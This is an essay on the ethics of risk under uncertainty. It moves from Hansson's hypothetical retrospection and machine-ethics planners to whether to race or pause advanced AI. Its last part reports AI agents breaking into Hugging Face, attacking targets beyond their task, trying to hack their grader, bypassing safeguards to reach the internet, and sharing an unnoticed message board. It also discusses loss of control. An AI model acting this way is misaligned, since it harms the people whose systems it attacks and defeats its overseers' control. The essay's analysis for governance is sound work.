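Three chemicals, A, B and C, each make five people ill. Doctors can identify A's victims. They can see that B has done harm, but not which five of the fifteen patients it harmed. Nobody can detect any harm from C, because the number of lung cancers in such a group varies by chance by more than five. Hansson rejects the view that undetectable effects do not matter. His rule of thumb is that studies of human populations reliably detect only increases of about 10 per cent or more. If a disease kills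 one person in ten, a chemical could add a 1 in 100 risk of dying from it without anyone noticing.

A manufacturer who asked only what he could defend after an accident would worry about A and overlook C. The full method of hypothetical retrospection also requires him to imagine C's five victims and work out the objection they could make, since none of them will ever make it. This is harder than imagining a fire, and technology assessors need a systematic procedure more than tank designers do.

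Hansson has proposed two such procedures. The first, from 2011, assesses arguments about future technologies in five steps, the last of which is hypothetical retrospection. The second, from 2018, is an ethical risk analysis meant to supplement ordinary risk analysis. The analyst identifies who bears the risk, who benefits from it and who decides about it, and a person may have more than one of these roles. She then looks for troubling combinations, such as people who bear the risk but neither benefit nor decide, and considers fairness, rights and power. In the Ford case, this would have drawn her attention to the child in the back seat. The procedure is closely related to hypothetical retrospection because it identifies the people to whom the decision-maker would have to answer.

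### Van de Poel's proposal

A government assessing a technology may also be unsure which moral view is right. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, takes a decision about a lockdown during the COVID-19 pandemic as his example. One approach is to score each option under each moral theory, weight the scores by one's confidence in the theories, and choose the highest total. With his invented numbers, the result is a full lockdown:

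| Option | Utilitarian (0.3) | Social justice (0.5) | Libertarian (0.2) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 30 | 10 | 60 | 26 |
| Partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 | 26 |
| Full lockdown | 20 | 50 | 0 | 31 |

Van de Poel objects that nobody knows how to put the scores of different theories on one scale. He also objects that a minister who relied on the total could not justify the lockdown to citizens, because she could show them the calculation but could not tell them which moral reasons had prevailed and why. He thinks public decisions about risk require at least that explanation. This objection resembles Hansson's complaint about expected utility.

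Van de Poel prefers deliberation that draws on reasons from different moral theories, all of which may be relevant, and he suggests hypothetical retrospection as one way to do this. The decision-maker would imagine each outcome, judge it by several theories or by values that people may hold in future, and try to avoid outcomes that are unacceptable on any credible theory. If she cannot avoid them all, she should not take the risk or, if she has to decide, should look for the least unacceptable outcome.

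Van de Poel's own example shows how soon the minister would have to look for the least unacceptable option. In another table, he supposes that social justice permits only a full lockdown, while the libertarian theory permits only no lockdown. Every option is then unacceptable on some theory, and not deciding amounts to having no lockdown. To find the least unacceptable option, the minister must compare how seriously a libertarian and an egalitarian would object, which van de Poel wanted to avoid. She would at least make the comparison openly and could give her reasons. He also allows that formal decision rules might help at this stage.

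Judging by future moral values would change hypothetical retrospection more than van de Poel suggests. Hansson has the decision-maker judge by the moral values she holds now. Van de Poel takes this to assume that she is certain of them, but a minister torn between liberty and equality can judge her options in retrospect twice, once by each value, using only her present values. If she also judged by values she expects people to adopt but does not share, she would lose Hansson's safeguard against letting predicted changes in values corrupt her judgment.

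Van de Poel's paper is a proposal and does not apply the method to a real decision. Hansson's procedures for technology assessment are also proposals. In 2007 Hansson wrote that he had no data from applications, and these papers do not provide any. Kolker and colleagues have since run a version of the method on a computer, but they used constructed cases, which do not show whether an engineer who used the method would build safer tanks. Researchers could test this by giving several design teams the same task, having half of them use the method, and asking independent engineers to compare the results.

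### Over-design, defensive records and cost

The short rule considers only what a designer could defend after an accident, which is half of the method. It gives her no reason to stop adding precautions. Suppose she is designing a defibrillator for public use. An extra confirmation step would make it less likely that someone shocks a bystander by mistake, but it would delay every shock by several seconds. If a patient dies because of the delay, nobody will call it an accident, and there may be no inquiry. Under the full method, she must also imagine facing that patient's family. A better short rule would be to make a decision one can defend whether or not an accident happens.

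The rule could also encourage people to prepare excuses. A manager might commission a report only to produce it later in his defence, or avoid asking a question because the answer would look bad in a file. American car makers had a reason to avoid such questions, since juries punished them for analysing safety and cost. Danley notes that the law was becoming more favourable to such analysis. Shortly before the best-known Pinto lawsuit went to the jury, the Supreme Court of California held in *Baker v. Lull Engineering* that a design could be judged by whether its benefits outweighed its risks. Schwartz believed that many companies still hesitated to do the analysis because they feared juries.

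A manager can check whether his defence is moral or only legal by asking whether he would give the same reasons to an injured person in private, and whether he would have chosen differently if he knew there would be no inquiry. Because he does the checking himself, a dishonest manager could use these questions to write a better excuse. An engineer from outside the project could read the reasons before the company builds anything, when it is still easy to reject them.

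The last difficulty is that designers have limited time and money. A car has thousands of parts, and nobody can imagine facing a victim for each of them. Designers would have to reserve the method for failures that could kill or injure people and for which they have a real choice, and rely on standards for the rest. Even then, money spent on a precaution is unavailable for other uses. Defenders of cost-benefit analysis, such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argue that it corrects mistakes people make about risk, such as overlooking some costs. Erman and Möller report that the philosopher Andreas Christiansen accepts this but denies that it justifies valuing every life saved equally, because people can have good reasons to spend more to prevent some deaths than others. A designer who accepts Christiansen's point can still begin with a table like Ford's, but she would then have to explain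 each line to the people it describes.

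## A version for computers

Designers do not have time to imagine a victim for every part of a car. A computer could compare thousands of branches quickly, but it would need exact steps for judging them, and Hansson gives none. Kolker and colleagues supplied some in a 2023 paper in machine ethics, the study of how to build computers that take account of right and wrong in their decisions. Most programs in this field either assume that an action has only one possible result or maximise expected utility. Kolker and colleagues wanted a program that could handle uncertainty without tying its users to one moral theory.

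### Arguments and attacks

The program starts by assuming that every choice was acceptable. For each branch, it generates an argument with a fixed form, which states that choosing this alternative was acceptable in the initial situation, although it led to this result with this probability. It then searches for objections. Kolker and colleagues use a framework from the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, in which an objection is one argument attacking another.

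Suppose someone chose alternative B and ended up in one of its branches. An argument from a branch of alternative A attacks her choice if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

1. Did B's branch violate a moral principle that A's branch did not?
2. Was B more likely than A to lead to a violation of that principle?

The second question implements the information constraint. A bad result does not count against B if A was just as likely to lead to one, because the chooser would have had no reason to prefer A. In the utilitarian version, the questions are whether A's branch turned out better and whether A had the higher expected utility.

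The program picks an alternative if nothing attacks any of its branches. If no alternative meets this condition, it picks the one most likely to end in an unattacked branch.

The choice between an apple and a coin toss for a holiday in Hawaii has three branches: the apple, a win and a loss. The winning branch attacks the apple, since a holiday is better and only the toss offered a chance of one. The apple's attack on the losing branch fails. The apple is better than a loss, so the answer to the first question is yes, but the answer to the second is no because the toss had better prospects. No attack on the toss succeeds, so the program chooses it.

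Kolker and colleagues put holidays in a higher class than apples so that they don't have to say how many apples a holiday is worth. Any difference in the higher class outweighs every difference in the lower one. The program would therefore choose the toss over an apple, or even over a lifetime supply of apples, if the chance of winning the holiday were one in a million. They acknowledge that the toss is much harder to justify in such cases, and that expected utility "clearly has a part to play". Someone using Hansson's method could say that the chance was too small to be worth an apple.

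### The library computer

In the library case, the computer can use other students' borrowing records to recommend a book to a student before her exam, or say nothing. If it recommends the book, there is a 0.6 chance that she reads it. She passes with a probability of 0.7 if she reads it and 0.3 if she does not, so her overall chance is

$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.54$$

If the computer makes no recommendation, her chance of passing is 0.30. Recommending the book also carries a 0.05 chance that the other students find out that their records were used. Kolker and colleagues give a pass a value of 1 and vary the negative value they give to discovery.

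| Cost if the others find out | Expected value of recommending | Expected value of saying nothing | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | Say nothing |

In all three tests, the program chooses the alternative with the higher expected utility, as it must when everything that counts is on one scale. Nothing can attack that alternative, because the answer to the second question is always no. Every other alternative has a lower expected utility, so at least one of its branches must turn out worse than some branch of the best alternative, and that worse branch can be attacked.

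With a single scale, the program gives the same answers as the rule that Hansson wanted to replace. If the factory owner entered his losses from fires and equipment, it would recommend the alarm at a 1 in 100 chance of fire and no protection at 1 in 1,000, regardless of what he would have to tell people injured in a fire.

The program does add reasons that a user can read. Kolker and colleagues imagine someone complaining that another choice would have kept a certain principle. The reply is that the other choice was more likely to break a different principle, and that the machine would choose the same way again. This is useful in a machine that has to explain itself, but it is the only defence available. It leaves out most of the arguments Hansson expects people to use, such as whether the victim gained anything from the risk.

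Users can also enter estimates in words, on a scale that Sherman Kent devised for intelligence reports. "Probably not", for example, means 30 per cent, give or take 10. This suits Hansson's view that people can argue from probabilities they do not know exactly. But the two alternatives in the last row of the table differ by only 0.01, so if we know only that the student would "probably not" pass without help, the choice could go either way.

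Two further tests go beyond a single scale. In one, discovery belongs to a higher class than passing, so the computer would say nothing however small the chance of discovery. In the other, the test with the data-protection rule, the computer also says nothing, because that option has an acceptability (the total probability of its unattacked branches) of 0.30 against 0. These figures assume that the student fails with a probability of 0.7 if the computer says nothing. Kolker and colleagues give 0.3 in another passage, but only 0.7 is consistent with their set-up.

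The program's printed steps give a different figure. In this test, the two theories attack in opposite directions, since the student's interests count against silence and the rule counts against recommending. The printed steps cancel such attacks, which would give silence an acceptability of 1. This doesn't change the choice here, but it could in other cases. If the toss for Hawaii also broke a rule against gambling, cancelling the opposing attacks would give the apple an acceptability of 1 and the toss 0.5, so the program would pick the apple. Counting both attacks would give both alternatives 0, leaving no basis for choosing between them. This is a serious gap, because combining theories is the main thing the program offers beyond expected utility.

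The library tests show that the procedure runs and that its answers change in a sensible direction when someone changes the values. Kolker and colleagues invented the case and its numbers, and did not ask anyone whether the answers seemed right. They say the method's judgements resonate with people, but these tests give no evidence of that.

### Sequences of decisions

The 2023 program makes a single choice, and a person has to list the branches. In 2025, Kolker and colleagues extended it to sequences of decisions. The user describes the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one situation to another. This description is called a Markov decision process. A planner then works out the possible plans, each of which specifies what to do in every situation at every time. It discards a plan if another is better by one moral standard and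 at least as good by all the others. It then applies the two questions to the remaining plans, treating each sequence of events that might follow from a plan as a branch.

Users can rank the moral theories, and an attack based on a lower theory fails if a higher one favours the plan under attack. They can also set an ordinary goal and a budget for reaching it, so that a program managing a company's investments does not bankrupt the company by giving to charity.

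The test case is a problem from the ethics literature. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and urgently needs some. His neighbour Carla has insulin, but he does not have permission to enter her house and take it.

In a simple version, Hal has to survive two hours until his next delivery, with a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour that he waits, so he dies with probability 0.84. If he steals the insulin, he and Carla both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1. The expected number of deaths is 0.5 if he steals and 0.84 if he waits. Two theories of equal rank apply, one that counts deaths and one that forbids stealing.

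Waiting is open to attack in the branches where Hal dies, which have a total probability of 0.84. Stealing is always theft, so it is open to attack in every branch and its total is 1. The planner picks the plan with the lowest total, so Hal has to wait. He would have to wait even if that gave him a 99 per cent chance of dying, because 0.99 is less than 1. Unlike Hansson's fallback rule, the planner does not account for how serious each wrong is.

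### What the planner tells Hal to do

The fuller version gives a different answer. The delivery is now 200 minutes away, and the planner works in ten-minute steps. Without insulin, Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying in each step. He has a 0.2 chance of being caught and forced to wait. Once he has taken Carla's insulin, she has a 0.1 chance of dying in each step until he replaces it after the delivery. He can also leave her money. Separate theories now cover Hal's welfare, Carla's welfare and theft. The last column gives the total probability of attacked branches, counting a branch once for each theory under which it is attacked.

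| Theories | Plan | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, equal rank | Steal | 0.109 |
| Hal's welfare above Carla's | Steal | 0 |
| Carla's welfare above Hal's | Wait | 0 |
| Both equal, plus a rule against stealing | Steal | 0.237 |
| Both, plus a rule against stealing without compensation | Steal, leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

Kolker and colleagues think that stealing matches intuition because Hal's life is at greater risk. They suggest that the 0.109 comes from branches in which he steals the insulin and dies anyway. This cannot be right under their own rules, because no other plan gives Hal better prospects and his death therefore doesn't count against stealing.

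Their figures fit another explanation. If Hal needs two steps to get hold of the insulin, he succeeds with a probability of

$$0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.128$$

which is exactly what the rule against stealing adds to 0.109. Eighteen steps then remain until the delivery, and the chance that Carla dies during them is

$$1 - 0.9^{18} = 0.85$$

Multiplying 0.128 by 0.85 gives 0.109, so this is the probability that Hal's theft kills Carla. The compensation result fits too. The larger sum has a 0.3 chance of not covering the cost of the insulin, which adds 0.3 × 0.128 = 0.038 to 0.109 and gives 0.147. (The published table ranks Carla's welfare second in this run, but the arithmetic fits equal ranks.)

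So the planner recommends that Hal take the insulin even though, if he succeeds, his neighbour will very probably die. Overall, stealing raises his chance of living by about 13 percentage points and lowers hers by about 11. That slightly increases the expected number of survivors, but few people would think it entitles him to take medicine she needs to stay alive. If he imagined explaining the theft to her family, the money he left would not help him justify it.

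The planner reaches this result because it counts Hal's death in full against waiting, although stealing would have saved him only about one time in eight. It gives Carla's death a weight of only 0.109, because Hal will probably die before he gets to her insulin. It discounts the rule against theft in the same way. But if it is wrong for Hal to set out to steal the insulin, it is just as wrong in the branch where he collapses on the way.

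As the table shows, the ranking of the theories can decide whether Hal steals or stays at home. Kolker and colleagues leave the choice of theories to stakeholders, such as the owner of a system, its regulators and the people it affects. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue that combining people's views cannot replace the work of combining moral considerations and only moves it elsewhere, often out of sight. Hal and Carla are both stakeholders and would presumably rank the theories differently, so somebody would have to choose between their rankings before the planner could start.

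### What the user has to supply

The planner solved the insulin problem in less than a tenth of a second, but that problem has only 286 combinations of situation and time. The computation grows quickly with the number of steps. If every step could go two ways, a twenty-step plan would have more than a million branches. Kolker and colleagues recommend the planner for small problems, and they have tried it only with simple moral theories. Kolker's website lists two related papers, one from a 2023 workshop and one from 2024 on space missions, but both came before the planner. Nobody seems to have published a successor.

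The planner looks back only from the end of each branch, so it adds up the good and bad along the way, and a later payment can completely cancel an earlier injury. Kolker and colleagues asked in 2023 whether we may ignore someone's unhappiness because we have made up for it by the end. The 2025 planner does not resolve this question.

The planner also compares only the actions that somebody has entered. Neither version lets Hal call an ambulance, or ring Carla's doorbell and ask whether she can spare any insulin. The program cannot detect that these options are missing, however many branches it compares. A person who imagined facing Carla's family would probably notice at once, because the family would first want to know why Hal had not asked her.

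## Racing or pausing the development of advanced AI

The leaders of the biggest AI companies say that a future system might escape human control, but they keep building more capable ones. Kolker and colleagues used hypothetical retrospection for choices that machines make, but nobody seems to have used it to decide whether to build advanced AI. Hansson might not agree with using it this way.

### Who chooses, and between what

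A laboratory, a government and a group of states face different choices. A laboratory can offer to join an international agreement but cannot choose one on its own. A government can stop the companies in its own country and propose an agreement to other governments, but only several states together can conclude one.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that a company should decide whether to race or pause. He agrees with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition. Hypothetical retrospection can help each possible decision-maker see what she would have to answer for, but it does not settle who should decide.

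She has four main options. She can race, developing more capable systems as fast as possible. She can pause regardless of what her rivals do. She can slow down with them, under an agreement that inspectors verify. Or she can continue, but state in advance the conditions under which she will stop.

Most of the disagreement is about three possible futures. Developers may lose control of a system, which then kills a great many people. The danger may prove small, so that ordinary precautions would have been enough. Or a less careful rival may build advanced AI first, and either lose control of it or use it to dominate everyone else.

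### What a decider can claim to have known

A decision-maker looking back on a choice can plead ignorance only of what a careful person in her position would not have known. Ignorance was a better excuse in 2023, when a public letter proposed a pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks that a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so trying to learn from them how to control later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

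By September 2026 he thought the industry must slow down. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and in July agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Amodei writes that they attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi points out that OpenAI had been training models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that it discovered this only after the attack.

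Nobody was hurt, and the damage was small. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That period ends in September 2027, so people can soon check at least this forecast.

Anthropic had such problems too. On 1 September, Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had paused some training, though it had earlier expected not to need a pause if its safeguards worked. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, explains that both companies had temporarily halted reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Later that month, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models. According to Business Standard's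 *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, one of them had bypassed safeguards to access the internet.

Anthropic had already weakened its promise to pause. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause development because it lacked adequate safeguards, unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

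Many people inside the companies were worried too. In July, employees signed a public statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the industry to prepare for a possible slowdown. A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signatories on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous. These people know the technology well, but the list does not show how many of their colleagues read the statement and declined to sign.

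Other people with influence over the decision reject the alarm. On 13 September, President Trump said that "very negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Hopkins, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and Dario Amodei All Asked to Be Slowed*). Two days later, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). In May 2025, more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face, David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, called the fear of losing control legitimate but "hyped up to a level that there's simply no evidence for" (quoted in Freedom Bunker, 2026, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*).

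A decider in December 2026 can no longer claim to be surprised if AI agents exceed their instructions or if a company is slow to notice. The incidents are much weaker evidence that a system will kill people, because breaking into a website takes far less skill than defeating every human attempt to switch a system off. So she could reasonably believe that the chance of catastrophe is low, but she could hardly defend believing that it is zero or never having asked anyone to estimate it.

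Sacks also suspects that Anthropic wants regulation that would keep out smaller competitors, and the company does have an interest in its public image. It raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). That is a reason to check Amodei's claims against METR's investigation and other outside evidence, but a poor reason to ignore his claims. An official who ignored them would have to tell the victims of a later disaster that he had done so because he distrusted Amodei.

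### The options in each future

The table gives the complaint that the decider would have to answer in each future, and marks the one that seems hardest for her.

| Option | Control fails badly | Danger proves small | Less careful rival gets there first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race on | You had seen the warnings and went as fast as you could (hardest) | You gambled with our lives and were lucky | Your racing made the rival hurry |
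| Pause alone | You left the work to people who took less care | Patients died waiting for cures, and you gave up your lead for nothing | You could have been first and stood aside (hardest) |
| Slow down under a verified agreement | You started again too soon | Patients everywhere died waiting for cures (hardest) | You trusted inspectors whom the rival deceived |
| Continue with stated stopping conditions | Your conditions did not stop you in time (hardest) | You stopped for false alarms | You stopped, and the rival did not |

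These marks are open to dispute, and they depend on who is deciding. A laboratory that pauses alone may go out of business, while a government that pauses alone may put its citizens' security at risk.

### Racing on

If losing control of advanced AI killed everyone, only an imagined evaluator could judge the decision afterwards. But the decider can also imagine facing people earlier, while they are dying. She can tell them either that the disaster was very improbable or that somebody else would have caused it anyway.

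Trump's remark is a defence of the first kind. It might be a good one if he could cite a careful, independent estimate that the danger was tiny, because it is acceptable to ignore sufficiently remote dangers. But merely predicting that these things won't happen would not satisfy anyone who had lost a child to one of them, particularly as the heads of three leading companies had asked for a slowdown the day before.

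Amodei cannot use this defence, because he writes that an extra year or two of research into making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend could "greatly reduce the risk". If he raced on while believing that, his only defence would be that his rivals had left him no choice.

Zuckerberg's example offers a different defence, that each company can look after its own safety and delay a model when necessary. Meta's delay supports this defence. But one company's care does not slow down a careless competitor, and holding back a finished model comes too late to prevent some dangers. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Elon Musk's similar view that research will hardly slow but companies can withhold new capabilities from the public. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested inside OpenAI at the time, so withholding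 them from the public would not have prevented the attack.

Instead of racing, someone who thinks the danger is serious can also continue development but commit to stopping if certain things happen. This commitment requires almost no sacrifice until one of those things happens, so racing without it is as hard to defend as leaving a factory without a fire alarm.

### "Others would have built it"

A laboratory that races may say that the disaster would have happened without it. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage that humanity has to face. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi reports that Amodei says flatly that others will go ahead regardless, and criticises him for affirming his commitment to the race.

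This defence works only if the others would have got there about as soon. Leading companies make that less likely to be true, because rivals copy what they discover. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models international restraint, assumes that a follower closes about a tenth of its gap to the leader every month through the spread of know-how. If that is roughly right, a leader that stopped would slow its rivals too.

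The defence also works only if the rival is at least as dangerous as the laboratory. A laboratory that claims this should have grounds for it, and those are hard to find. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, admit in *People must remain in control of the future* that they do not know what standards other laboratories apply.

Even if both premises are true, many people think that "somebody else would have done it" does not excuse a wrong. A guard who tortures a prisoner cannot defend himself by pointing out that another guard was ready to take over. Bernard Williams imagined a harder case. George, a chemist, can take a job developing chemical and biological weapons, and if he refuses, a more zealous colleague will take it and work faster. By accepting, George might slow the work down, so he has a reason that the guard lacks. Williams nevertheless thought that any theory on which George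 should obviously accept leaves out something important.

A laboratory that says it is more careful than its rivals is in George's position. It has to show that its presence makes the outcome better, for instance because its competitors adopt its precautions, and not just that it is no worse than they are. Amodei claims that Anthropic has this effect. He says it asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. That is some evidence, but it comes from the company itself, and thezvi doubts that imitating Anthropic's practices would be nearly enough.

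If a laboratory is really continuing to develop advanced AI because of its rivals, it would stop if they all stopped. If it would continue anyway, the rivals are an excuse. A laboratory that would stop can prove this in advance by publicly offering to do so. Someone at the laboratory looking back on a disaster could then say that it had offered to stop on terms that its rivals refused.

Anthropic's position on a pause is unclear. According to Fudan University's summary, a report Anthropic published in June 2026 favours a pause only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stop together and can verify that the others have stopped. In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing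 the Frontier Essay*, thezvi interprets him as meaning a pause that China does not join, and asks him to say whether he would want one that included everybody. Only the reason about authoritarian states depends on what others do. If the other two are enough to justify continuing, he would continue even if everyone else stopped, and he should defend the choice on those grounds.

### Pausing alone

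Pausing alone is hardest to defend if a less careful rival builds advanced AI first and disaster follows. The decision-maker can say that she refused to take part in something she thought wrong, and that she spent the time on research others could use. The survivors may reply that she knew what her rivals were like, and that avoiding wrongdoing herself did not make anyone safer.

The strength of this reply depends on how much more dangerous the rival is. Suppose that a laboratory that races has an 80 per cent chance of being first, and a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it is. By pausing alone for a year, it would cut its chance of losing control to 5 per cent but its chance of being first to 40 per cent. (All these numbers are invented.) If the rival's chance of losing control is *r*, the total chance of disaster is

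$$0.8\times0.10+0.2r \ \text{ if it races,} \qquad 0.4\times0.05+0.6r \ \text{ if it pauses alone}$$

The last column of the table covers the case where both sides instead slow down under an agreement, which halves the danger from each side but doesn't change which is more dangerous.

| Rival's chance of losing control | Race on | Pause alone | Both slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0% | 8.0% | 5.0% |
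| 15% | 11.0% | 11.0% | 5.5% |
| 20% | 12.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% |

Pausing alone lowers the total risk only if the rival's risk is below 15 per cent, one and a half times the laboratory's own. If the two are equally dangerous, pausing alone helps whenever the laboratory learns anything from it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) assumes roughly equal danger. It treats a Chinese victory as about as bad as an American one, because whoever built a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, would probably fail to control it.

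These percentages do not settle the matter, because Hansson's method also allows the decider to care about who does what. At 20 per cent, pausing would add two points to the total risk but reduce the chance that the laboratory's own system caused the disaster from 8 per cent to 2. George might think this reduction decisive, but many people would find that self-indulgent when the possible victims are everyone alive.

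How long a leader can safely pause is also uncertain. In the baseline of *Agreements Have a Clock*, a leading country can stop for about twelve months before the follower overtakes it. That figure reflects the modellers' assumption that the follower needs twelve months to catch up, so the estimate must come from elsewhere. The Hindustan Times column *The Jensen Huang Panic* says that the American lead over China was widening, and thezvi also thinks the lead is large enough to allow for caution.

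A lead over China is of little use to Anthropic against its closest competitor, OpenAI, which is in the same city. Neither company can count on being a year ahead of the other. Even so, Anthropic decided in November to delay the first stage of training its next model from November to January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay, and that both companies acknowledge that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. UA.News adds that smaller experiments continue and that Amodei will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on security. A six-week delay may do little for safety. But if Anthropic keeps its place afterwards, its rivals will find it harder to claim that they would fall behind if they did the same.

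### Slowing down under a verified agreement

An agreement to pause answers the complaint that rivals would get ahead, provided that inspectors can detect cheating. The pause is then hardest to defend if the danger proves small, because the whole world will have waited for the benefits of AI. The deciders can reply that they did not know the danger was small, but this is a good reply only if they used the pause to find out.

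Waiting can also be dangerous in itself. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that pauses while its supply of computing power keeps growing. During the pause, it is still exposed to whatever risk its existing model poses. Afterwards it catches up quickly because it has more computing power, so it spends less time passing through the dangerous levels. In the paper's scenario, a twelve-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the total exposure and later saves 0.201. If exposure works as it does in ordinary survival analysis, the net saving of 0.173 would raise a 70 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe to

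$$0.70 \times e^{0.173} \approx 0.83$$

The later a pause starts, the less risk it removes and the more it adds, because the model the laboratory is holding is more dangerous by then. The two effects cancel out if the pause starts at month 12.8, and any later pause raises the overall risk.

The result depends on the assumption that going twice as fast is only twice as risky per month. If risk rises faster than speed, catching up quickly could add more risk than it avoids. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts this build-up of unused computing power among the ways a pause can backfire, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warns that development could become extremely fast once an agreement ended. Negotiators therefore have to decide in advance how the slowdown will end. If they did not and a disaster followed the end of the agreement, they could not defend the omission by saying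 they had not been warned.

People often dismiss such agreements as unattainable. Hahn, in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, takes Anthropic's June proposal seriously but considers a global pause structurally unlikely. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to exclude China from the governance of AI. The Chinese complaint has some basis. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants any slowdown to leave the United States and its allies ahead, and wants to keep advanced chips out of China in the meantime. A government has little reason to accept a pause that keeps it in second place.

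But the obstacles partly depend on what the deciders do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models the race as a game between a frontrunner and a laggard, finds that a mutual pause becomes more stable as the winner's advantage shrinks. So states could make an agreement likelier by promising to share the benefits. In the same model, a pause is rational in more cases when states moderately doubt that superintelligence is possible than when they are sure it is. A company that tells investors that superintelligence is certain and close may therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

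A government or company cannot argue that agreement was impossible if it never tried to get one. The United States and China set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents in September, which is a start. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman had discussed with his staff a voluntary pause that rival laboratories would join, though a consensus might be hard to reach. A decider who proposed reasonable terms and was refused has a defence if control later fails.

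### Continuing with stated stopping conditions

Amodei says Anthropic is doing roughly this. He writes that he believes people can build AI safely, but "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Altman and Brockman similarly write that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future.

The option is hardest to defend if control fails when none of the laboratory's conditions for stopping has been met. The laboratory's best defence would be that it had named the warning signs experts expected, let outsiders look for them and stopped whenever one appeared. Amodei's sentence would not support that defence, because it relies on a belief, which outsiders cannot check. thezvi objects that Amodei explains neither why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely nor why he expects to notice if it cannot. A company's leaders have strong reasons to avoid concluding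 that it cannot build AI safely, including the money people spent on its shares in November.

"We will stop if a model gets out of its test environment" is a better condition because outsiders can tell whether it has been met. OpenAI did something similar in September. Such a condition does not help if the first escape is catastrophic, but the escapes so far have been smaller.

Two more of Amodei's measures contribute to an adequate set of conditions, though neither is strong yet. Anthropic will wait fourteen days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to help build later models. It has also committed to giving independent evaluators access like that of employees. OpenAI's shared message board went unnoticed for months, so fourteen days may be too short to discover similar problems. And thezvi reports that the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access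 they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

After a disaster, survivors would also point out that Anthropic changed its rule about pausing in February 2026. A company that can rewrite its conditions for pausing when they become burdensome has told the public only what it currently intends. The remedy is to have someone outside the company enforce them. Amodei partly accepts this, saying that only legislation can make all companies comply.

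If the laboratory stops because a condition is met, it will be pausing alone and will have to answer the complaint that it stood aside for a rival. It should therefore consider that complaint before stating the condition. Otherwise it will first face the complaint when it is supposed to stop, and will take it as a strong reason to continue.

### The lives that delay costs

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, every year of delay will leave some families in the same situation as his. If the danger proved small, someone might have to tell a widow that her husband died because the government had slowed down AI.

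One can compare the numbers. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent five million deaths a year, so that a two-year delay costs ten million lives, and that a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. (The five million is invented.) The delay saves lives on average if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than

$$\frac{10\ \text{million}}{8\ \text{billion}} = 0.00125$$

or 1 in 800. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, and that two years of research would halve it, should accept the delay forty times over. Someone who thinks that the chance is one in a million should not accept it at all.

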